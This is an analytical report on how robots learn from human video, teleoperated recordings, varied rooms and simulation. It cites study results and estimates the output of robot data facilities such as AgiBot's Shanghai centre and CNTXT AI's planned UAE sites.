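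In April 2026, Generalist followed this with GEN-1, a model pretrained on more than half a million hours from people wearing low-cost devices and on no robot data. It then needed about one hour of robot data per task. The company compared three versions on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones:

| Model | Vacuums | Boxes | Phones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 without pretraining | 2% | 13% | 42% | 19% |
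| GEN-0 with pretraining | 50% | 81% | 62% | 64% |
| GEN-1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because the two models seem to differ in little else. The increase from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence about data, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, practice by trial and error, and new methods for running the model, and the company doesn't separate their effects. The company also doesn't say how many attempts the percentages are based on, but it reports that the robot serviced more than 200 vacuums in a row. A run of 200 without a failure would normally mean a failure rate below about 1.5%, unless the company picked its best run.

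Generalist's 2025 post has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", which is nearly the opposite of Abu Sheikh's claim. Both could be right about their own position, since Generalist already has a huge collection of data and most robot makers don't. Generalist also compared its data suppliers by training models on eight datasets from three outside partners. On tasks requiring dexterity, the prediction errors differed by less than 5% between the best dataset and the worst. That could mean that suppliers are close to interchangeable, though small differences in prediction error sometimes lead to large differences in how often robots succeed.

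Toyota Research Institute studied the same question using recordings made mostly with robots. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes policies pretrained on almost 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks. The researchers ran about 1,800 blind trials in random order on physical robots and more than 47,000 trials in simulation. In the more demanding conditions, the pretrained policies could learn new tasks with a third to a fifth of the usual data, and they improved steadily as the pretraining data grew. The institute belongs to a carmaker and doesn't sell recordings, so this is some of the more disinterested evidence that data helps. It provides little evidence about recordings of people without robots.

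### When more human video adds nothing

*LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Chinese retailer JD, is the clearest example of more recordings failing to make a robot better. It varied only the human video used for pretraining and kept the robot data fixed at 250 hours. An AgiBot G1 attempted three tasks, involving a mouse pad, headphones and a cup, 20 times each. Without human video, it succeeded in 55.0% of attempts. Its success rate was the same with 5,000 hours of video, when software tracked the hands and used their positions as the movements to imitate, although it was higher with 3,000 hours.

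The same 5,000 hours raised success to 85.0% with a different kind of label, or 51 of 60 attempts instead of 33. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A second model made the new labels without tracking hands. It compared each frame with the next and compressed the change into a short list of numbers, which the policy learned to predict. Xiang and colleagues think that hand tracking fails when the camera moves or an object hides the fingers, and that the policy then learns the wrong movements.

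Ma and colleagues had much better results with tracked hands. In one test against new backgrounds, a model that learned only to predict video succeeded 13.0% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a model that also learned hand movements for half of the footage. The results most likely disagree because of data quality, since Ma's team discarded so much data and converted every source to the same coordinates. In a separate test, the conversion alone improved results by nine percentage points. For CNTXT AI's phone recordings, the choice of tracking software and the rules for rejecting files may therefore affect customers more than the number of hours delivered.

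Human video can also fail to help because it doesn't match the robot's situation. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments on three robots in different laboratories, which makes the results less likely to depend on one machine. Two of the robots had two arms with grippers, and the third was a Unitree G1 with fingered hands. The tasks were putting objects into a container, placing a cup on a saucer and filling a grocery bag. For each task, the robots made 20 attempts in familiar conditions and 20 with new objects and surroundings.

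Adding human recordings improved scores by up to 30%. One robot became worse at filling the bag, perhaps because the placement of its arms made its operators move differently from the people in the recordings. Eight hours of varied recordings did little by themselves, and so did recordings of people doing the task in the robot's own setting. The varied recordings helped only when training also included two hours of recordings from the robot's setting, and then eight hours of them helped more than two.

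The EgoVerse dataset has 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people. Part of it comes from industry, and the co-authors include employees of Scale AI and Mecka AI, which supply such data. But the robot trials used only the part that university laboratories recorded with camera glasses under a shared protocol. The study did not test how the industrial part, which is closer to what CNTXT AI sells, affects robots.

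The robot's earlier training matters as well. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used just 14 hours of human video at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models. The video showed something missing from the robot data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or the idea of sorting eggs by colour. They ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment:

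| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour (accuracy) | 57% | 78% |

These gains appeared only in models already pretrained on a wide range of robot data. Human video brought no benefit to models with none of that pretraining, or a quarter of it. The study supports Pertsch's remark to Davison that human data was not a silver bullet. It also suggests that buying a few hours of recordings of people could help a company with a large robot dataset but might do little for a newcomer.

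GEN-1 is the main counterevidence, because its pretraining included no robot data. Scale may explain the difference, since a model may learn from half a million hours what it can't learn from 14, but no published experiment has measured how results change between those two amounts.

Two other studies from autumn 2026 found that much of the outcome depends on an intermediate stage of training. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), a robot with 20 demonstrations of a task performed poorly even after its designers added all their matched human recordings. After broader training on many tasks, which included about 90 hours of robot data, the same 20 demonstrations were enough for 80% success in familiar conditions and 60% in new scenes. In *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), a humanoid succeeded at four real tasks 15.0% of the time without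 human data and 62.5% with it. Most of the gain came from recordings of people's whole bodies. Removing them lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for removing the recordings of hands.

### An hour of human video against an hour of teleoperation

The few direct comparisons differ on how many hours of human video can replace an hour of teleoperation. *HumanNet* (2026) provides one, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises an older one from EgoMimic, a project by Kareer and colleagues.

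| Study | Human data | Robot data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 hours | The same number of hours | Prediction error | Human data better, most clearly on new tasks |
| *HumanNet* | 1,000 hours | 100 hours | Prediction error | About equal, human data slightly ahead on some tasks |
| EgoMimic | 1 hour, plus 2 hours of robot data | 3 hours | Task score | The mixture better |
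| Kareer and colleagues | 3 to 5 hours per task | A similar amount from the same robot | Robot trials | Nearly equal for eggs and dresser, robot data better for clearing tables |
| Kareer and colleagues | 3 hours | 7.45 hours from a different robot | Robot trials | Both helped, neither matched data from the same robot |

An hour of human video thus seems to be worth between a tenth of an hour and somewhat more than an hour of teleoperation. The two largest comparisons measured only prediction error, and the EgoMimic result is for adding a little human data to robot data, not replacing robot data. *HubEgo-100K* mentions another project, DexWild, in which too high a share of human data made the robot perform worse.

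Where human video does better, speed is part of the reason. *HubEgo-100K* cites one measurement in which a person demonstrating a task by hand needed between an eighth and a fifth of the time an operator needed through a humanoid. An hour of human video therefore contains several times as many examples. Comparing equal numbers of demonstrations or equal spending would be fairer, but the studies in the table mostly count hours.

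Ma and colleagues' simulations allow a rough comparison between recording human video and recording robot demonstrations. Against new backgrounds, a model with 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task did better than one with no human video and 50 demonstrations per task. The video saved 45 demonstrations on each of 50 tasks, or 2,250 in total, which would take less than 40 hours to record at a minute each. That saving alone would not come close to justifying 5,000 hours of video. The video makes sense only if the same pretrained model goes on to learn thousands of tasks or serves many robots, which is what most buyers hope for.

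### Whether anyone has answered Brooks

EgoScale is the best reply so far to Brooks, whose view would suggest that tasks such as separating a card from a deck or using a syringe need touch. Its policy sometimes managed both tasks using three cameras, an instruction and the state of the robot's own joints, though the robot was far less reliable than a person. EgoScale also found that finger movements were essential. A model pretrained on wrist movements alone often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

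Physical Intelligence's result is weaker evidence against Brooks than it looks, because the robot learned to grip from robot data only. Kareer and colleagues left grip out of the video data because they found it too hard to judge from video how far a hand had closed around an object. The video taught the robot where to move and what to do there. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. The announcement's title mentions a "Robot Olympics", apparently a reference to the challenge by Holson that Brooks cites. Success at those tasks would count against Brooks's pessimism about dexterity, but not against his point about video, because fine-tuning can draw on robot data.

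Video might also carry some information about touch without recording it directly. When a person working with bare hands feels a cup begin to slip, they tighten their grip, and the camera records the correction. A teleoperator usually can't feel the cup, and Generalist says the lack of force feedback makes teleoperated movements slower and less fluid. So human video may contain better reactions to touch than robot data does, even though neither includes the sensation.

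Some laboratories are now recording touch. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand with touch sensors, and Ma and colleagues mention Being-H0.8, a model that learns from both vision and touch. The decisive experiment would train two otherwise identical policies on the same tasks, one with touch data and one without, and compare them on work such as threading a bolt or lighting a match. None of the large studies of human video has reported this comparison. Until someone does, phone recordings like those CNTXT AI requests are a reasonable purchase for teaching robots to fold and tidy, but a risky one for work that people do largely by feel.

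## Experiments on staged rooms, real workplaces and simulation

CNTXT AI plans to build mock homes and workplaces, but it promotes its recordings from real ones. It argues that footage from active workplaces can expose models to changing conditions that controlled demonstrations may miss, EconoTimes reported, and that simulation alone does not provide enough variety. The company could reasonably record both in its own rooms and on its partners' premises. Its argument for real workplaces assumes that robots gain a lot from variety and that the variety has to come from real places.

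Most datasets can't show whether more rooms help, because datasets with more rooms usually also have more hours of data, and more hours often help by themselves. The informative experiments keep the amount of data fixed and change only its variety. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that controlled studies are still rare.

### Many rooms against many repetitions

Many later studies build on an experiment in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024). People used handheld grippers to record two tasks, pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places with a different object in each. The researchers trained 21 policies per task on different portions of these recordings. They then took a robot arm to eight new places with new objects and gave each policy 40 attempts in shuffled order. Testers scored the attempts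 from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success.

The paper's raw scores allow a comparison at about 450 demonstrations in total:

| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations per place | Mouse score | Pouring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 112 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | About 56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 32 | About 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The score on the mouse task more than doubled when the same work was spread over more places. The pouring score improved less and stopped improving after 16 places, perhaps because 14 examples per place are too few for a harder task.

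Collecting more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In a set of 16 places with four objects each, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations per place with one object in each, since further objects in the same place added almost nothing once there were 16 places. Using this method, four people collected enough data for two new tasks in an afternoon. In one of these, towel folding, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts in unfamiliar places. This was an easy version of the task, because the towel was already partly folded, lay nearly straight and needed only one more fold.

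The scores roughly follow a power law, in which the distance from a perfect score shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of places doubles. A fit to the paper's raw mouse scores gives:

1 − S = 1.26 · N^(−0.683)

S is the score and N the number of places, each with its own object. The fit reproduces the paper's forecast that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. Now suppose that a company can pay for 10,000 demonstrations of this task:

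| Rooms | Demonstrations per room | Distance from a perfect score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The shortfall would be about 23 times as large for the robot trained in 10 rooms as for the one trained in 1,000. The plan in the middle row uses the recommended 50 demonstrations per room and gets most of the gain with a fifth of the rooms, so it is probably the better purchase if travel and setup cost anything.

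These are rough predictions for one simple task. Lin and colleagues tested no more than 32 places and fitted the law to six points, too few to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data. The fit is loose at the low end, where it predicts 0.70 for eight places but the robot scored 0.56. The law also leaves out the number of demonstrations per room. Ten may be too few, since cutting the number from about 110 to 14 in the 32-place set lowered the mouse score from 0.92 to 0.85. For very precise work, more data may not be enough. *Physical AI* describes a simulation study by Xu and colleagues in which the number of demonstrations required grows without limit as the permitted error approaches a threshold.

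The law still poses a problem for CNTXT AI, because floor space limits how many rooms it can build. If a mock room takes up 300 square feet, the 30,000 square feet the company has announced could hold at most 100, with no space left for corridors or offices. Staff can change the furniture, lighting and objects, but a refurnished room may be less useful for training a robot than a new one. Contributors with phones can record in thousands of homes far more cheaply, although their recordings contain no gripper or robot movements.

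### Homes that π0.5 had never seen

*π0.5* (2025) describes a similar test by Physical Intelligence with a much more capable robot. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. It trained versions of its model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct samples for each version. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data.

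Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes themselves. For these tasks, data from enough other homes could replace recordings from the customer's own home, which is a strong argument for buying varied data. But a model trained on the same 104 locations without the broader first phase of training did significantly worse.

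Physical Intelligence also tested the robots in three real homes that were new to them. The robots carried out jobs lasting two to five minutes, with ten trials per task, and succeeded consistently at a range of them. Their scores in the mock homes were representative of their scores in the real ones. This is the best evidence that performance in a staged room can predict performance in a real home, though it covers only three homes and a few tidying tasks.

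### Which kinds of variety help

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has a collection of more than a million recordings from over 100 settings, all made with one type of robot. Shi, Chen and colleagues drew three samples of equal size from it for *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). One contained recordings from a tenth of the settings, another covered the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the final test, and the third contained a tenth of the recordings from every task. Each model was pretrained on one of these samples, given the same further training on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich, and then tested in 120 attempts.

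The model scored 0.28 without pretraining, 0.33 with few settings, 0.36 with few tasks and 0.46 with the full range. Roughly 100,000 recordings therefore added only 0.05 when they came from few settings, compared with 0.18 when they were spread widely. When the objects and surroundings changed, the full range beat the few-settings sample by 0.13 and the few-tasks sample by 0.08, so variety of places mattered somewhat more than variety of skills. Several AgiBot employees co-wrote the paper, but the result gives AgiBot no obvious advantage over its competitors.

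The best kind of variety also depends on what the robot will face. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. The first policy did 6.6 percentage points better in new scenes, and the second did 9.4 points better with new objects. A hotel chain whose rooms are nearly identical but whose guests leave many different things in them should therefore pay for variety in objects before variety in rooms.

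Varied movements can also help. For a coffee-making task, *EmbodiSteer* (2026) kept the number of computer-planned demonstrations at 200 and found that success rose as the paths between start and finish became more varied. A well-furnished mock kitchen would therefore be less useful if demonstrators always reached for a cup in the same way.

Variety among operators, by contrast, can make a policy worse. If two people steer a robot's hand along the same path but one moves twice as fast, a policy that predicts the next second of movement is trained on two different answers for the same image. Shi and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the usual speed at each moment and rescaled the recordings to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they would have gained from two and a half times the pretraining data. An older study that *HubEgo-100K* summarises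 found that 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill produced a worse policy than 200 from one experienced operator.

Results seem to differ for recordings of people without robots. When Punamiya and colleagues increased the number of people from 1 to 16, keeping the total at two hours in one scene, their model became better at predicting the movements of someone new. With four hours in total, more scenes also improved the predictions, and extra people mattered less as the number of scenes grew. A model that learns from human video may benefit from seeing many people because their heights, hands and habits differ. However, this part of the study measured only prediction error, which Lin and colleagues found often fails to track success on a real robot. For now, CNTXT AI has a reason to record many people on video while using a few well-trained operators for its robots.

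The evidence on whether training data should come from many kinds of robot is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on AgiBot's machine adapted to a different two-armed robot slightly better than one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment's 22 kinds of robot, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.38. It scored higher on four of five tasks but was clearly worse at folding shorts. The datasets also differ in quality and content, so the comparison shows only that many robot types aren't essential. In a study that *Physical AI* cites, Ai and colleagues found that adding computer-generated robot bodies helped a policy control unfamiliar robots substantially more than adding data from the existing bodies did. A facility could probably start with one or two good robots, unless its customers need a policy that works on robots for which no data has been recorded.

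By contrast, a 2026 study by Long and colleagues, reviewed in *HubEgo-100K*, found that more variety in scenes, objects or interactions did not consistently improve a model trained on robot data and 200,000 clips of everyday human video. Even when the human video helped, it changed results by only one or two percentage points, so there was little benefit for variety to increase. This counts against assuming that any varied footage is good enough, but it doesn't outweigh the gains that Lin's and Shi's teams measured on physical robots.

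### Whether the places have to be real

None of these experiments compares staged rooms with active workplaces while keeping the tasks, hours and number of places equal. Lin and colleagues used real places, but their result could come from the number of places rather than from their being real.

A busy hotel kitchen has disruptions that a mock one may lack. People interrupt, tools go missing, steam covers the camera and someone moves the pan halfway through a task. A robot that will face such events seems likely to benefit from examples of people handling them, and this is the most plausible part of CNTXT AI's argument.

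*HubEgo-100K* is an example of what recording at work can produce. Hub Labs, a data company in San Francisco, released 10,124 hours of recordings from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads during tasks such as bricklaying, wiring and engine repair. The paper counts 15,548 environments, each defined as one person's kitchen, workshop or other setting, and 83% of the hours come from workplaces. A company can therefore collect such variety with phones, but the paper reports no test of whether robots learn from the recordings.

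Real settings also produce a lot of unusable footage. Long and colleagues found that adding 3,976 hours of unscripted daily life to their robot data made their model slightly worse than training on robot data alone. When they kept only clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, a quarter of the total, the model became slightly better than with robot data alone. Footage of a worker turning away to answer a colleague is realistic but may contain no useful movement. CNTXT AI's review of each file could remove much of this footage if it checks for the right things.

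A robot meant for real homes can also learn from recordings made elsewhere, as long as it gets data from many homes too. When Physical Intelligence removed laboratory data from the pretraining of π0.5, the robot performed significantly worse in the mock homes. The laboratories had simpler tabletops than a home, and some of the tasks, such as grinding coffee beans, were unrelated to the test. The drop in performance doesn't show that staging itself helps, because the laboratory data also covered other robots and more tasks.

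### What CNTXT AI means by diversity collapse

CNTXT AI uses the word "collapse" for the failure of narrowly trained robots to cope with change. Researchers have long studied this problem as out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on cases unlike those in the training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, scores fell gradually as the number of places went down, rather than suddenly as "collapse" suggests.

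*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) explains one cause well. If every recording that goes with "pick up the cup" shows the cup in the same spot, a policy can succeed by memorising one movement, without looking for the cup. When someone moves the cup, the policy reaches for the old spot. More recordings of the same scene only reinforce that movement. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the researchers quadrupled the demonstrations, but the robot still scored at least 34 percentage points lower on changed versions of the tasks than on the familiar ones. In a trial with a physical arm, they compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 divided among four layouts that required different reaches for the same instruction. They conclude that repeating the same movement can't replace demonstrations of different ones.

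Staff in a mock room could vary the recordings cheaply by moving the cup, the shelf and the robot between takes, so that the same instruction calls for a different movement. A facility that pays by the hour and leaves the furniture in place would produce many hours of the least useful recordings.

The research so far supports CNTXT AI's description of the problem but provides no evidence about its solution. The company appears not to have published a test of its method. Web and news searches found none, though one could exist in a technical archive or patent record they did not cover. A fair test would train two policies on equal amounts of data, one with the company's method and one without, and compare them in unfamiliar rooms.

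### The case for simulation

The experiments on variety also support using simulation. If a robot needs 1,000 rooms, a computer can generate them by changing the walls, lighting, furniture and objects, without anyone visiting a house. It can start each attempt from the same position or a slightly different one, and no real objects get broken. CNTXT AI's claim that simulation alone does not provide varied examples is therefore weak if it refers to the amount of variety.

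For some skills, simulation alone has been enough. The T-shirt folding by Chen and colleagues described earlier is one example, and grasping is another. For its GraspGenX model, NVIDIA generated 2 billion simulated grasps with thousands of object shapes and many gripper designs. No data facility could collect a comparable set by hand, since a person making one grasp every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than 600 years. NVIDIA, which sells the computers that run such simulations, says the model proposes reliable grasps for objects and grippers it has never seen, and works on several common grippers without further training. In Ai and colleagues' study, the best policy trained on computer-generated bodies controlled a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without any additional training.

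Mixing simulated and real data often works better than using real data alone. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri and colleagues added simulated demonstrations to real ones for a robot arm and a humanoid, which improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%. The simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones, so a facility can benefit without an exact copy of a kitchen. On this evidence, a customer with a small set of real recordings should usually try adding simulation before paying for many more hours of recording.

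World models could further reduce the need for real rooms. They learn from video how a scene changes, so no one has to write out the physics. In *DreamGen* (2025), researchers from NVIDIA and several universities adapted a video model to a humanoid robot and used it to generate videos of the robot doing new things. Software estimated the robot's movements in those videos, and the robot trained on them. It learned 22 new behaviours, some in unfamiliar surroundings, although people had teleoperated it for only one pick-and-place task in one place. This is the most direct challenge to a business that sells variety, because the model created variety from a small amount of real data.

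Companies already use this approach. According to NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse*, LEM Surgical generates training data for a spinal surgery robot with an NVIDIA world model. The robot can't safely learn by making mistakes on patients, but the article doesn't report how much the generated data improved it.

There are still good reasons to want real recordings. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for complex physical environments. Their company has invested heavily in real data, so they have a stake in the argument. But a simulator contains only the variation that someone thought to include, and a world model can show a plausible movement that would fail on contact. Tests by Ma and colleagues also showed that good video prediction doesn't guarantee good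 control.

CNTXT AI's claim is therefore too broad when applied to grasping and some cloth folding, but it is more convincing for work that depends on friction, liquids or the behaviour of other people. Real data is also needed to check whether simulated training works on a physical robot.

### Tests and risky tasks in staged rooms

Such checks are the best use of mock rooms. Lin and colleagues warn that scores from separate rounds of their tests are not comparable, because the rooms and starting positions differed. A company with a permanent mock kitchen could test every new version of a robot with the same table, lamp and cups for years. Physical Intelligence used its mock homes for numerical comparisons and kept the real homes for a final, more realistic trial.

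Staff can also stage events that are rare in a working day or too dangerous to wait for. They can drop a glass, block a fire exit or put a child-sized dummy in the robot's path, then reset the room and repeat the test. NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* recommends simulation for rare and safety-critical situations, and a simulator is the safer place to begin. A mock room would come next, to test the robot's real brakes and sensors.

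Staged rooms are also useful for recording care work. Before releasing *HubEgo-100K*, Hub Labs removed recordings of care tasks performed on another person, along with footage showing other people's faces or private documents. Under similar rules, a real clinic would lose much of its most relevant footage. In a mock ward, staff could record how to help a patient sit up, with an actor playing the patient. The ward could also have force sensors and teleoperated robots that a working hospital might not allow near patients.

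These tests would be informative only if CNTXT AI kept some rooms out of its training data. A robot that has practised in a mock hotel room for months should do well there, so its score would be poor evidence of how it will perform in a customer's hotel.

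## What similar facilities have produced and what CNTXT AI's could

CNTXT AI's sites will have to provide rooms for testing robots and also produce data that someone will pay for. Some other companies already produce such data by paying operators to control a building full of robots, while others give people cameras or an app and use no robots.

Companies that record teleoperated robots and companies that record people both report their output in hours, but the hours aren't equivalent because only teleoperation records a robot's commands and joint movements. CNTXT AI plans to record both robots and people. Al Bayan describes CNTXT AI's phone contributors separately from its sites in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, so the sites' floor area limits only part of what the company can deliver.

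### AgiBot's site in Shanghai

The closest match for the UAE plan is AgiBot's data centre in Shanghai's Pudong district. It covers 3,000 square metres, compared with about 2,800 for CNTXT AI's. KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* describes a bedroom where robots fold clothes, a dining area, a kitchen and a supermarket with stocked shelves and a checkout. Nearly 100 robots work there, each with its own instructor, who steers it with handheld devices or a virtual reality headset. AgiBot finished the centre in just over a month, so CNTXT AI's plan to open a first site in November was plausible.

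Operators run the robots 17 hours a day, according to Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025). One person can't operate a robot for that long, so the site presumably runs two shifts and needs close to 200 operators.

The robots produce 30,000 to 50,000 "data points" a day. KrASIA doesn't define the term, but Yao Maoqing, who runs the centre, says a robot typically needs hundreds of data points to master one skill. So a data point is most likely a single demonstration, such as one folded shirt.

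How many hours that amounts to depends on the length of a typical demonstration. AgiBot says its public collection, the one Shi and colleagues sampled, has about 2,976 hours across just over a million recordings, or 10.7 seconds each. At that length, the centre would record 89 to 149 hours a day, or only 0.9 to 1.5 hours per robot. If the average were 25 seconds, as in the small teleoperated dataset described earlier, each robot would record 2.1 to 3.5 hours a day.

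Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the time the site is open. The rest probably goes to putting objects back, repeating failed attempts, fixing robots and changing operators. Toloka's rule that an hour of work yields an hour of data seems to greatly overestimate the output of a facility full of humanoid robots.

A new site is also likely to start slowly. AgiBot's centre produced just over a million data points in its first two months. That is about 17,000 a day, roughly half the lower daily figure it later reported.

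The Chinese technology site Leikeji reports a far larger number, a million hours of data released by AgiBot. A million is almost certainly the number of recordings, not hours. A hundred robots recording nonstop for 17 hours a day would need more than 19 months to reach a million hours.

### State-backed centres and data that doesn't fit

AgiBot built the centre because it could not use existing data. Yao told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose article KrASIA translated, that open datasets were inconsistent, and that recordings from an arm with six joints did not suit an arm with seven. In AgiBot's own first attempts, with a few thousand data points, the robots learned the actions but struggled when the colour of an object or the lighting changed.

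Incompatible recordings are a bigger risk for the shared centres that Chinese governments support. One, a humanoid robot training ground in Shanghai backed by national and local authorities, opened in January 2025. Chinese state media reported that it had more than 5,000 square metres, over 100 robots from more than ten makers, and a target of 10 million recordings that year. Meeting that target would require about 270 recordings per robot per day, close to AgiBot's lower rate.

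If Yao is right, a company that makes one type of robot could use only part of such a collection. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that Yao overstates the problem, because pretraining on data from 22 kinds of robot helped a model learn to control another. Even so, the number of recordings is a poor measure of a public centre's success, because the centre can meet its target while robot makers leave most of the data unused.

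CNTXT AI faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it bought one type of robot, its data would be consistent, but most of its customers would be companies with similar machines. Data from ten types would appeal to more companies, but there would be fewer hours of it for each type.

### Networks that record people

Objectways, a data-labelling company in the southern Indian town of Karur, records people in the simplest way. A worker there wore a camera on his forehead and folded hand towels in a fixed sequence, starting again if he missed a step or took more than a minute, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2025. The company had sent 200 such videos to an American client. It employed more than 2,000 people, about half of them labelling sensor data from self-driving cars and robots, so most of its business was not recording.

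One employee told the newspaper that the team sometimes had to delete 150 or 200 videos because of mistakes in folding or placing things. The article gives no overall rejection rate, but if a team deletes that many videos for every 200 it delivers, almost half its recording time is wasted.

Larger networks produce far more than any building described here. Scale AI, a big American supplier of training data, said in September 2025 that it had completed more than 100,000 hours of data for physical AI. A buyer can't tell from that total how many of the hours came from robots. Generalist's rate of more than 10,000 hours a week is about 43,000 a month.

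Hub Labs is a better guide to what CNTXT AI's network might hold. Its 12,227 contributors supplied 10,124 published hours, an average of 50 minutes each. If CNTXT AI's 100,000 contributors had each supplied as much, the company would have about 83,000 hours, four times the amount of human video in EgoScale. The true figure could be much lower, or higher if the company pays a core group to record every day.

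### Robo.ai's 30,000-hour order

CNTXT AI also has a competitor in Dubai, the Nasdaq-listed technology company Robo.ai. In *Robo.ai Unit Wins First AI Robot Data Contract* (2026), Robo.ai announced that a subsidiary would supply 30,000 hours of robot training data over 12 months. The hours must be "valid", which seems to mean roughly the same as CNTXT AI's accepted hours. The data is to include colour and depth images, movement paths, and force or touch readings.

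The buyer is DaBoss.AI, an American company that supplies data to AI developers. Its co-founder Aiden Zhu said the venture would let DaBoss provide data to its Silicon Valley clients. The release describes DaBoss as a strategic partner of Robo.ai. An order from a partner that hopes to resell the data is weaker evidence of demand than one from a robot maker that intends to train on it.

Robo.ai reported a first delivery within two weeks, in *Robo.ai completes first Middle East data collection deliveries* (2026). A month later, in *Robo.ai initiates revenue recognition for intelligent data business* (2026), it set a "baseline" target of 10,000 hours for all of 2026, below the 26,000 or so that steady delivery of the order would require by the end of the year. The baseline may be a cautious minimum, or the work may have started slowly. On 1 May, in *Robo.ai CEO issues letter to investors on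 2025 financial results* (2026), the company was still "aiming to deliver" tens of thousands of hours.

Robo.ai also said in the March release that it wanted to grow by adding capacity to collect and annotate another 30,000 hours with partners in India, where it saw an advantage in varied settings and annotation work. It would get robots from manufacturers in East Asia. Dubai would thus be a base for the business, with much of the work done elsewhere. CNTXT AI similarly has a network of contributors in more than 20 countries.

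The February release gives no price, so Robo.ai's accounts are the best available check on the order. Its revenue was $37.3 million in 2023, $12.0 million in 2024 and $950,000 in 2025, according to data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 2025 figure comes from the annual report filed on 30 April 2026 and covers a period before the order.

Robo.ai earned at most about $0.7 million from robot data in the first half of 2026, according to its unaudited results. Its total revenue rose to $55.1 million, as Yang (2026) reported in *Robo.ai公布2026年上半年财务业绩* for the Chinese outlet DoNews, but $54.4 million of that came from QC Capital, which Robo.ai bought on 15 June. The remaining $0.7 million, compared with $0.6 million for the whole company a year earlier, includes the data business and may include revenue from another acquisition.

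Robo.ai also had $2.1 million in cash at the end of June. Filling the order with teleoperated robots would take about 80 of them, if each recorded two hours a day for 26 days a month and 60% of the recordings passed review. AgiBot's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, says in an article on the website of Shanghai's Lin-gang Special Area that robots of the kind AgiBot makes should cost less than 200,000 yuan ($27,500) once production is large enough. At that price, 80 would cost $2.2 million, more than Robo.ai's cash. Robo.ai could lease robots or use a partner's. It could also record people using handheld grippers and touch sensors, which might satisfy the contract without robots.

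The table puts the operations side by side.

| Operation | What it records | Size | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, Shanghai | Teleoperated robots | 3,000 m², nearly 100 robots | 30,000 to 50,000 data points a day |
| State-backed centre, Shanghai | Robots of more than ten makes | Over 5,000 m², over 100 robots | Target of 10 million recordings in 2025 |
| Robo.ai, Dubai | Robots, people or both | Not stated | Target of 10,000 hours in 2026 |
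| Objectways, Karur | People with head cameras | Over 2,000 staff, most in other work | 200 towel videos for one client |
| Hub Labs | People with phones | 12,227 people | 10,124 hours published |
| Generalist | People with worn or handheld devices | Not stated | Over 10,000 hours a week |

### What 30,000 square feet could yield

The output of a robot data facility is a simple product:

accepted hours per month = stations × recorded hours per day × working days × share accepted

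Judging by the Shanghai sites, 60 stations is a reasonable assumption, but 12 recorded hours per station per day is far too many for teleoperation. Those figures would give about 11,200 accepted hours a month if the stations ran 26 days a month and 60% of the recordings were accepted.

CNTXT AI's space would fit 93 robots at about 30 square metres each, as at AgiBot, or 56 at about 50 square metres each, as at the state-backed centre. Estimates for AgiBot range from 0.9 to 3.5 recorded hours per robot per day. The share of those hours accepted is the least certain number, since none of these companies publishes it for robot data. Half is a plausible low figure, given Objectways's deleted videos, and 80% is a guess at what an experienced team might manage.

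| | Low case | High case | Planner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
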